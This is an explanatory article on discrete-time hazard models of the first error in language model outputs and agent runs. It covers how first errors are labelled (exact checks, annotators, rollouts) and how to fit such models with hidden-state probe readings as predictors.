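# Discrete-time hazard models of the first error in language model generations

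## What is a hazard model of a language model's first error?

A discrete-time hazard model describes how the risk of an event changes from one step to the next. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or the failure of a machine part. For a language model, the event is the first mistake in a generated text or in an agent's attempt at a task. The hazard is the probability that this mistake occurs at a particular step if no earlier step contained one. The approach suits language models because they write one token at a time, and anyone with access to a model's internals can take measurements at each token that might help predict the mistake.

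### How a language model writes, and what one can measure

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the generation loop in detail. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2-small) and passes these lists through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2-small). It uses the resulting list at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. This is called autoregressive generation because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

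A run is one pass from the prompt to the point where generation stops. The prefix at a given step is the prompt and everything in the run up to that step.

The output log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token it produced. A token with probability 0.9 has a log-probability of about −0.1, and a token with probability 0.01 has one of about −4.6. Adding these values over a run gives the log-probability of the whole sequence. The measurement requires almost no extra computation because the model already computes these probabilities. A low value does not necessarily indicate an error, since several good wordings may share the probability. A model can also assign a probability close to one to a false statement.

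A language model's hidden states are the lists of numbers inside its layers. Pakniyat proves that the hidden state at one position is determined by the prefix alone and does not change when later tokens arrive, so a measurement at token 40 cannot be affected by token 41.

A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a single number, the probe reading. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use logistic regression, a standard choice. For a hidden state **h**, the reading is σ(**w**·**h** + b). The function σ converts the weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, plus a constant b, to a value between 0 and 1. They used 100 mathematics problems to choose the weights **w** and the constant b so that the reading would be high for runs with a wrong final answer and low for the others.

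An agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. When the model emits a tool call, generation pauses, the tool runs, and the surrounding software adds the result to the context before the model continues. One such round, called an agent turn, is a natural time step for a hazard model. In ordinary text, a step may be a single token or a line of reasoning. The formulas are the same, but a hazard of 0.01 per token implies far more frequent errors than a hazard of 0.01 per turn, because a turn usually contains many tokens.

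### Hazard, survival probability and risk set

Let T be the first-error position, meaning the smallest step number at which the run contains an error. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models that use tools, defines it in the same way, though what counts as an error needs a definition of its own. The hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

where the bar means "given that". The survival probability is the chance that the run is still free of error after step t. To get that far it must pass every step in turn, so the chances of passing multiply:

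S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Both formulas are standard in medical statistics, and *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* gives them in this form. A continuous-time hazard is a rate and can exceed one, but a discrete-time hazard is a probability, as *Survival prediction models* points out.

The risk set at step t is the set of runs that have reached t without an error and can still make one. The simplest estimate of h(t) is the number of first errors at t divided by the size of the risk set. A run is right-censored if observation stops before any error occurs, so its first error, if there is one, comes after the last observed step.

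Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at every step and 1,000 runs begin. The expected numbers, rounded to whole runs, are these:

| Step | Risk set | First errors at this step | Still free of error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 20 | 826 | 8 | 818 |
| 69 | 505 | 5 | 500 |
| 100 | 370 | 4 | 366 |
| 200 | 135 | 1 | 134 |

If each step has a 99% chance of success, half of the runs contain an error by step 69. First errors become rarer down the table only because fewer error-free runs remain; the hazard is constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, the share of error-free runs falls to s at about step ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 68.97. With p = 0.995, half of the runs contain an error by step 139, so halving the hazard roughly doubles the length of task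 that a model can complete without error half the time.

The definition allows the hazard to vary over the course of a generation. Much of the pessimism about long outputs assumes a constant hazard, as Arbuzov (2025) observes in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. If every token goes wrong independently with probability e, the chance that a text of n tokens is error-free is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Arbuzov argues that only some 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. He therefore proposes one error rate for the few consequential tokens and another, close to zero, for all the others. Pakniyat derives a weaker version of the pessimistic result. If the hazard never drops below some value α, the chance of M correct claims in a row is at most (1 − α)ᴹ. Whether such a lower bound exists depends on the model, the task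 and how claims are judged, and the architecture alone does not guarantee one.

Measured hazards do change over the course of a generation. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per step, in 20 runs, and fed the model's own answers back into its context. Among other tasks, the model had to recognise record codes that had already appeared. Up to step 200, Serval counted 7 first errors of this kind in 3,713 steps at risk, a hazard of 0.0019. After step 200 there were 12 in 1,063, a hazard of 0.011. The later steps were partly harder, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the model deteriorated during the run. Repeats of a code from 150 or 300 steps back could only occur late in the ledger, and at short distances the model missed no more repeats late than early. False alarms on new codes also became much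 more common.

### Why the first error and not the share of wrong steps

The same ledger experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. At each step the model also had to write a counter that went up by one. Without inserted text, it made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model made a counter error in all 20 runs, with a hazard of 0.0071 per step. Yet 5,072 of the 8,000 lines (63%) had a wrong counter, a rate about ninety times the hazard.

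The gap comes from mistakes that carry forward. In a follow-up without the irrelevant text, Serval altered one line of the model's own history so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value, and the offset remained 16 to 20 steps later. Most of the wrong lines in such a run result from one event. Whether they count as errors depends on the definition. The "step accuracy" of Sinha and colleagues measures only the update, so a line that correctly adds one to a wrong number counts as right.

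Models are also more likely to make a mistake after an earlier one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.031 for reasoning steps that follow a correct step and 0.089 for steps that follow an error. That difference could arise simply because harder problems produce more errors at every step. Sinha and colleagues ruled this out for their own task, a running sum of numbers that the model looks up in a dictionary, by planting wrong answers in the earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

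An error rate taken over all steps mixes the chance of an error after an error-free prefix with the chance of an error after an earlier one. The first-error hazard measures only the chance of an error after an error-free prefix. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same restriction to a search task. A step enters the denominator only if everything before it in the response was valid, and observation ends at the first error or at successful completion. When the search required the model to register a new state, the first-error rate was 29.72 per 10,000 such opportunities.

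This restriction discards everything after the first error. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests language models as simulators of stateful software, where they must predict the response to each call in a sequence. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call, and at most 9.8% of scenarios were still exact after ten. Judged by the first error alone, all four models fail almost immediately. A score computed call by call still separated them, with DeepSeek V4-Flash reaching 66.9% over the first ten calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 40.4%. A first error also doesn't determine how a run ends, because a later claim can correct an earlier one, as Pakniyat notes. S(t) is therefore the probability that no error has occurred by step t, not the probability that the final answer is correct.

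### Three clocks

Survival analysis needs a time scale, or clock, and work on language models uses three.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, measure time in output tokens. They asked Qwen3-8B several times for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another finished with 353 after 3,032 tokens, and a third was still calculating when it hit the cap of 4,096. The event in their analysis is the end of the response, right or wrong, not the first error. The response that ended in 353 went wrong earlier, when it gave the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33. A first-error model that measures time in tokens would set T to the position of that mistake.

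Serval and Sinha and colleagues both count steps, where a step is a ledger line for Serval and a lookup with an addition for Sinha and colleagues. The third clock is the time a human would need for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per human-minute, which would give each agent a half-life, but he has since revised the claim.

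Tokens and steps pass during a run, so an observer can see at which one the error occurred, whereas human time is a property of the whole task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that treating human time as a clock inside the run requires assuming that a task of t human-minutes behaves like the same failure process left running for t minutes. METR's data cannot test this assumption because they never show the same task at two lengths.

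A hazard that is constant in one unit may vary in another. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.01 per step and works on a task that would take a person two hours. If the first hour's work takes the agent 20 steps and the second hour's takes 60, the chance of a first error is 18% in the first hour and, for runs with no error in that hour, 45% in the second. The hazard per human hour more than doubles even though the hazard per step is constant. Similarly, at a constant hazard of 0.0001 per token, a reasoning step of 100 tokens has a hazard of about 1%, and a step of 1,000 tokens has a hazard of 9.5%.

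### The question of precedence

Such a model can include probe readings to test whether they change before the first error. If a run first goes wrong at step 40, the probe reading might change at step 35, or only once the wrong text is in the context. Even an early change would be of limited use if the output log-probabilities had shifted at the same time.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well different predictors identify failed runs. They scored them by AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one; chance is 0.5. On 200 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, their probe scored 0.953 and the log-probability of the whole sequence scored 0.676, but the probe used the last token of a finished run, after any error had occurred. A probe reading from the first reasoning step alone still scored 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a classifier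 given only the words of that step. For agents, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that internal states predict failure before behaviour does. With Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping benchmark WebShop, its probe's score rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third.

In both studies the probe predicts whether the run will eventually fail, not the step at which it first goes wrong. A high reading at the first step could mean that a mistake is coming or that the problem is hard. Discrete-time hazard models can help tell these apart, and they are already used on agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits one to agents' steps, but its event is the first time an agent claims instead of deferring, and its predictors are experimental conditions and model families. No published study appears to have fitted one to first errors with a probe reading as a predictor.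 Such a model would compare runs that have no errors before step t and have similar log-probabilities up to that point, and estimate whether those with a higher probe reading just before t are more likely to make their first error at t.

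## How is the position of the first error decided?

Fitting a hazard model requires the first-error position T for each run, or at least a range of steps that contains it. A program can check each step against a known answer, or a person or another model can read the run and mark the first wrong step. For agents, researchers usually work back from a failure to the mistake that caused it. They can also restart a run from many intermediate points to see which ones still lead the model to the right answer. These methods do not all locate the same event, because a model can make a false statement long before it loses its chance of reaching the right answer, and can also lose that chance without making a false statement.

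### Exact checks

Labels take the least work on tasks where a program can compute the right answer, such as Serval's ledger or the running sums of Sinha and colleagues. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of three-digit numbers and compared the first digit of each answer with that of the true sum. They then had the model solve school word problems and write every intermediate calculation as an equation in a fixed format that a program could find and check. This needs no human reader, but they kept only problems that require nothing but addition and checked only the hundreds digit, where most of the model's errors fell. The check therefore misses errors in later digits, such as 583 instead of 586, and correct sums of the wrong two numbers.

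Formal proof languages extend the idea to harder mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, and treats a step as wrong if its line fails. The check is exact for the Lean line but not for the written step, so a sound step can be labeled an error. In one example, a sound step relies on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its Lean line fails because it names the theorem in a form that the installed library does not accept.

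### Human and model readers

Most reasoning is hard to check this way, so someone has to read it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Their labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. For most of the data they stopped at the first negative step, which gives T directly. Neutral covers ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Anyone using the data has to decide whether to count these as errors, which makes T earlier in some runs. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, which is not a high bar when the label has to identify the exact step.

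In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in 3,400 solutions. One problem is to find an angle with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The next step rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, which is valid in itself but starts from a false value. Readers could disagree about whether that step is correct, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error.

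Experts sometimes disagree about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts, and to as many as five if they disagreed. They discarded a solution when no three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the error-free solutions but on only 47.8% of those with an error. The discarded solutions are probably the ones whose errors are hardest to locate.

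Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured the disagreement on physics problems. In a pilot, six annotators each read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% of the time to within one step. For the main set of 237 solutions, Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both the physicists and the debate named a step, they matched in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then settled the disputes without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the debate.

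Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first false claim, and a plausible claim without proof does not count. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step, even if it is true. If a solution makes a true but unproven claim at step 3 and a false one at step 7, T is 3 under the *LeanPRM* rule and 7 under Yeadon and colleagues' rule. *LeanPRM* suggests that this may be why its verifier often flags an earlier step than ProcessBench does, but does not test the explanation. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older definition that combines two different events. A step counts if its reasoning is wrong, or if it puts the correct solution out of reach unless the model revises it.

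Language models read faster and more cheaply than people, but Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that the models struggled to locate the first wrong step in students' solutions even when given the reference solution. Newer datasets therefore use both models and people. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two models label every run and humans review the labels. Two human reviewers agreed on more than 95% of error positions in a sample of 200 runs. That sample included only runs on which the two models had agreed about every step, so the figure does not cover the difficult runs.

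None of these collections gives a model's hazard directly. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed their labellers wrong solutions that looked convincing, and only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly. ProcessBench takes equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Dividing first errors by the size of the risk set in such data gives the hazard of the sample, which will usually be higher than the model's.

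### The decisive error in agent logs

When an agent fails after a hundred steps, its developers mostly want to know which mistake caused the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, call an error decisive if correcting that one step, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it done properly, would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps can meet this condition, so they take the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also takes the earliest, but lets the run continue from the corrected step without assuming that the rest goes well. If the agent tends to make a second fatal mistake later, correcting the earlier one leads to success under Qi and colleagues' assumption, but perhaps not in an actual rerun.

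The decisive step often comes before anything looks wrong. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears in the output at step 19. The annotators placed the error at step 16.

The decisive error can also come well after the first error. Qi and colleagues marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, an average of between seven and eight per run, of which only one per run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), while 104 persisted to the end and 22 stayed in the run without consequences. A first-error model needs the earliest error, which a label for the decisive one does not provide. According to *DCFA* (2026), AgentErrorBench marks mistakes that set off a cascade, whereas TRAIL marks every error in a run. Labels like TRAIL's therefore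 identify the first error.

These labels are expensive. Qi and colleagues had three annotators read each of 486 failed runs. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.91 on 400 customer-service and tool-use runs but 0.67 on 86 coding runs, which average 120 steps. Models are much worse at finding the decisive step. On the coding runs, the best of seven models asked directly named it in 17.4% of cases, and Qi and colleagues' own multi-stage system reached 24.4%. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

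One way to avoid relying on a reader's judgment is to correct a suspected error and rerun the generation to see whether the outcome changes. According to *HPFA* (2026), the training labels for AgenTracer, a model that locates agent errors, come from replaying runs with corrections and from planting faults in them. The position of a planted fault is known, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that such a fault may not resemble the errors that models make on their own.

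Most of these datasets, including Qi and colleagues' collection and the 184 runs used in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), are also limited because they contain only failed runs. Their risk sets therefore omit the runs that stayed at risk and succeeded.

### Rollouts

A rollout is a new continuation of a run from an intermediate prefix. If the model continues the same prefix many times, the share of correct final answers estimates the chance of success from that point. This method requires an answer key, a lot of computation and a threshold for labeling steps, but nobody has to read the steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step mainly by its success rate relative to the previous step's, and a looser threshold labels more bad steps as good. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and changed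 46.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, apply rollouts to wrong answers by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They split each answer at blank lines and merge neighbouring pieces until every step has at least 400 tokens. They evaluate the bare problem (step 0), the prefixes that end at steps 1 and 2, and then every second prefix. They generate 8 rollouts from each of these, and then 16 from some of them in a second pass. One rollout in each set takes the most likely token at every position, and the others sample at random. Each rollout can have at most 4,096 tokens.

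The fraction of correct rollouts from the prefix ending at step t is an estimate of its value V(t). Subhnil and colleagues then look forward along the run and take the best value reachable at or after each step:

V\*(t) = max { V(t′) : t′ ≥ t }.

The run fails at the first step where V\*(t) is at most 0.1. With this threshold, a prefix with one success in 8 rollouts (0.125) counts as recoverable, but a prefix with one success in 16 (0.0625) does not. A run that is already below the threshold at step 0 is a capability gap, because the model hardly ever solves the problem. If the value falls below the threshold for good partway through, the run has lost recoverability at that step. If the last evaluated prefix is still above the threshold, the run is a near miss, meaning that it ended in a wrong answer but another attempt from the same point might well have succeeded. Capability gaps made up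 56% of the smaller model's wrong runs and 53% of the larger model's. Loss partway through accounted for 39% and 38%, and near misses for the rest.

In the following invented example, two runs share the same text up to step 8, then diverge, and both end in a wrong answer.

| Prefix ends at step | Run A: correct rollouts | Run A: V\* | Run B: correct rollouts | Run B: V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
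| 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

In run A, V\* first drops to 0.1 or below at step 8, so this is the failing step. It can be found more quickly by locating the last recoverable prefix, because Subhnil and colleagues prove that the failing step is always the next one evaluated after it. Here the last recoverable prefix ends at step 6, and the next evaluated prefix ends at step 8. Step 4 is not the failing step, although all eight rollouts from it failed, because three of the eight from step 6 succeeded. An older rule picks the first step with the lowest estimated value and would choose step 4. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, the two rules agreed on only 15% of the runs that the smaller model lost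 partway through and 12.5% of those that the larger model did.

Run B never fails in this sense. Two of the eight rollouts from step 10 succeed, so it is a near miss.

### What the prefix can settle

At the end of step 8, a monitor has the same text in both runs. Run A has already lost recoverability and run B has not, but only because of what the model writes next. Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a function of the prefix can return the failing step only if the prefix already determines it. This limit also applies to probes, because hidden states are computed from the prefix. How often a prefix doesn't determine the failing step is unknown, because Subhnil and colleagues did not measure it.

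This is awkward for a hazard model. At step 9, run B belongs in the risk set and run A does not. An analyst can tell this from the finished runs, but a monitor watching either run in progress cannot determine whether the hazard at step 9 applies to that run.

A monitor with a good estimate of the current chance of success could still estimate the probability that the run is lost. The true chance of success from a prefix is an average over everything the model might write next. If that chance is 0.01, and the run continues in the same way as the rollouts, the probability that the chance ever rises back to 0.1 is at most one in ten.

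A locally invalid step, by contrast, can be labeled from the text up to and including that step. If step 4 contains a false equation, no later text can make it true. A checker can therefore determine the risk set while the run is in progress. This is a little less true under some conventions. Under the ProcessBench rule, for example, a checker may need the rest of the solution to decide whether a missing justification matters.

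In practice, either event can occur without the other. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to school problems and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. Yeadon and colleagues found them in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers. Conversely, a model can follow a valid approach that doesn't lead to the answer, so that every line is true but the success rate falls to zero. Rollouts can also mislead, because a continuation that reaches the right answer through a bad argument counts as a success, and a sound prefix that needs more than 4,096 further tokens can look unrecoverable.

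### Errors that the model corrects

Under the local definition, a mistake still determines T even if the model retracts it two lines later. Counting only mistakes that the model never corrects would make T depend on later text again, and a monitor could not determine which generations are in the risk set. With rollouts, a mistake that the model usually repairs does not count as a failure.

It can also be hard to tell whether a correction took place. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning and had a model classify the continuations. Of 119 continuations labelled as self-correction, human annotators judged that 86 had ignored the planted error. Exploratory reasoning caused the most debate in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot. Under their rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

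Some corrections may leave no trace in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a run by Qwen2.5-14B in which an internal measure of the model's answer differed from the written reasoning from step 4 to step 6 and matched it again at step 7, with no written backtracking. If this was a real revision, a reader could not have told from the text when it happened.

### Labels that are late or too coarse

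A late label can make a probe that reacts only to errors already written appear to predict them. If the model makes a mistake at step 10, the probe reading jumps at the end of that step, and the annotator places the error at step 11, the probe appears to have predicted the error one step ahead. In the physics pilot, annotators differed by exactly one step in about a fifth of comparisons. If a fifth of the labels in a dataset were one step late, this probe would appear to predict a fifth of the errors. Labels that are too early do not cancel the effect, since they only make the probe appear to react late on other runs.

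Noise in the rollouts also tends to make labels late, because the label depends on the last prefix that looks recoverable. If a prefix has a true success chance of 0.05, which is below the threshold, and its one non-random rollout fails, there is still a 30% chance that at least one of the other seven succeeds. One success in eight is enough for the prefix to count as recoverable. If a run ends with five such prefixes, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them delays the label. The problem is smaller when the true chance is closer to zero, or with 16 rollouts, where a prefix needs two successes to count as recoverable. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, labels agreed with a reference based on deeper sampling 64% of the time with 8 rollouts and 75% with 16. Of the 815 runs that lost recoverability partway under one set of rollouts, 84 had a different failure type under another.

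The probe reading can also be mistimed. Because of a flaw in how they stored positions, Subhnil and colleagues read hidden states up to 512 tokens before the end of the intended step, and in about half of the runs the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. This error has the opposite effect and would understate how early a probe reacts.

Even a correct label may be coarse. In run A, the rollouts show that the loss came after step 6 and no later than step 8, but nobody evaluated step 7. Such a label is interval-censored, meaning that T is known only to lie between two points. With steps of at least 400 tokens, this interval spans at least 800 tokens. Human labels have the same problem if time is measured in tokens, because an annotator who marks a paragraph does not specify which token within it contains the error.

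Survival analysis can handle this without guessing the exact step. If the event falls after step L and no later than step R, the run contributes the probability

P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R),

which for run A is S(6) − S(8). Recording the event as exactly step 8 would make the label one step late whenever the loss happened at step 7, and a probe reading from the end of step 7 would then pass for a warning. A fair test of whether the probe leads can use only readings from before the interval opens, which in this run means step 6 or earlier.

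## How is the model fitted with a probe reading as a covariate?

Once every run has a first-error position, or a last step through which it was error-free, fitting a hazard model is an ordinary binary regression. The predictors need more care, because a probe reading taken slightly too late, or from a probe trained on the same runs, can make errors look predictable when they aren't.

### One row per step at risk

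Suppose a run makes its first error at step 4. It had to pass steps 1 to 3 and then fail, so the model gives this outcome the probability

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × h(4).

A second run stops after five steps without an error and contributes five factors of the form 1 − h(t). The likelihood is the product of all nine factors, and fitting means choosing the hazards that maximize it. If the hazard is the same at every step, the product is h(1 − h)⁸. Its logarithm, ln h + 8 ln(1 − h), peaks where 1/h = 8/(1 − h), which gives h = 1/9. Dividing the one first error by the nine steps in the risk set gives the same answer.

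Each factor corresponds to one row of data:

| Run | Step | First error here? | Factor | Latest usable probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 − h(1) | end of prompt |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 − h(2) | end of step 1 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 − h(3) | end of step 2 |
| A | 4 | 1 | h(4) | end of step 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 − h(1) | end of prompt |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 − h(2) | end of step 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 − h(3) | end of step 2 |
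| B | 4 | 0 | 1 − h(4) | end of step 3 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 − h(5) | end of step 4 |

Run A has no row after step 4, even if the model kept writing. A logistic regression of the third column on any set of predictors maximises this product. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020) also uses this equivalence. The regression can treat rows from the same run as independent because each factor is already conditional on the run having passed all its earlier steps. The equivalence assumes that run B stopped for a reason unrelated to its next error, an assumption discussed in the section on runs with no observed error.

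### Process reward models already use this likelihood

A process reward model is a language model trained to judge each step of a solution. Many of the training objectives for these models are the likelihood above, though researchers in the field rarely mention survival analysis. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the likelihood as a distribution over the position of the first wrong step, with position T + 1 for a solution of T steps that has no error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) labels steps up to and including the first error and trains on one binary outcome per step. It also divides each solution's loss by its number of steps, so a row from a short solution counts for more. With runs A and B, if A ends at its error, this weighting raises the constant-hazard estimate from 1/9 to 1/8.

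*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also comes closest to a hazard model in name. It uses the same h(t) and S(t), but its event is entry into a wrong state, from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, rather than the first false statement. For each failed solution, the training loss rewards the model for putting the failure at the right step, as the likelihood does, and an extra term rewards it for predicting that a failure happens at some step. With runs A and B, the extra term raises the constant-hazard estimate from 0.111 to about 0.178. This may well help to rank solutions, which is what Zhang and colleagues want, but the fitted values are no longer maximum-likelihood estimates of the hazard.

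In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to stopping at the first error, since a model may correct itself. They estimate a "break" probability, that valid reasoning becomes invalid at a given step, and a "repair" probability, that invalid reasoning becomes valid again. With a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.2 at each step, the reasoning has a 0.83 probability of being valid after two steps and a 0.81 probability of never having broken. The break probability is a hazard, but it covers breaks that follow a repair as well as the first break. Repair data are scarce because the human labels in PRM800K mostly end at the first error, so Gan and colleagues add three solutions labelled only by their final answer for every one with step labels.

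All of these models use information from step t to estimate h(t), so h(t) is the probability that a step already generated is wrong. Forecasting an error requires predictors that are available before the step is generated.

### Adding the probe reading

The hazard model with a probe reading is

logit h(t) = α(t) + β z(t − k) + γ x(t − k).

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The baseline α(t) lets the hazard change with position for reasons the other terms don't capture. The probe reading is z, and x is a statistic of the model's output, such as the mean log-probability of the last twenty tokens. Both come from k steps earlier, where k is the lag. A positive β means that among runs at the same step with the same x, those with a higher reading are more likely to make their first error at that step.

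A logistic probe produces a number between 0 and 1, and most readings may be close to one end of that range. It therefore usually works better to use the probe's weighted sum before σ is applied, expressed in standard deviations. Suppose the hazard at an average reading is 0.01, β is 0.8, and a run's reading is two standard deviations above average. The odds at the average reading are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. The higher reading multiplies them by e^(0.8 × 2) = 4.95, which gives odds of 0.050 and a hazard of about 0.048. Over ten steps at that reading, the chance of a first error is 39%, compared with 10% at the average reading.

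The logit is one choice of link, the function that connects the hazard to the sum of predictors. The main alternative is the complementary log-log link,

h(t) = 1 − exp(−exp(α(t) + β z(t − k) + γ x(t − k))).

The complementary log-log link follows from assuming that errors arise in continuous time, that predictors multiply the error rate, and that we observe only the step in which each error occurs. The two links give almost the same result when hazards are small. In the example above, the hazard is 0.049 under the complementary log-log link and 0.048 under the logit. With a baseline hazard of 0.3, which is plausible for a whole agent turn on a hard task, the same probe reading gives a hazard of 0.83 under the complementary log-log link and 0.68 under the logit.

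The complementary log-log link has an advantage for language models, where the size of a step is partly arbitrary. If an analyst merges two successive steps that share the same predictors, the baseline rises by a constant and the coefficient β stays the same. Under the logit link, β changes, although only slightly when hazards are small. The complementary log-log link is therefore the better choice for comparing a coefficient per token with a coefficient per paragraph, but the comparison is still approximate because the probe reading changes between the tokens of a paragraph.

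The most flexible baseline has a separate constant for each step (step dummies), but it requires errors at every step. A step at which no run failed gets an estimated hazard of zero, whatever the probe reading, and contributes nothing to the estimate of β. Step dummies suit data with twenty agent turns and tens of thousands of runs. They would not work for Serval's ledger without inserted text, which had 400 steps and 19 first errors of the recognition kind. With so few errors, an analyst can fit only two or three broad intervals, or a smooth curve with a few parameters, such as a spline in the logarithm of t. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a hazard schedule that depends only on position, and deducts more points from a solution the earlier its first error comes.

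Without a baseline, β will absorb any upward trend that the hazard and the probe readings share as the context grows. The probe will then appear to identify risky moments even if its readings only track how long the run has lasted.

### Reading the state before the error

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) explains that the model computes its probabilities for token i + 1 from the final hidden state at token i. If token 40 is the first wrong token, the last state before it is therefore the state at token 39. The state at token 40 already has the wrong token as its input, so a probe that reads it may simply detect that token. This is useful for catching errors but does not show that the model's internal state changed beforehand.

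*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) is an example of the other design. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers multiple-choice questions, and the study reads the hidden state at the answer letter. In the other, the model cites entries from catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and the study averages the hidden states over all the identifiers in the response. Both readings are sensible for checking a finished answer, but neither could be used in a hazard model to predict an error at the tokens it was taken from.

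The same rule applies to longer steps. With a lag of one, the reading for step t comes from the last token of step t − 1, and the reading for the first step comes from the end of the prompt. A longer lag of k steps leaves the first few steps without a reading. The analyst can start the risk set at step k + 1, but the model then does not cover earlier errors.

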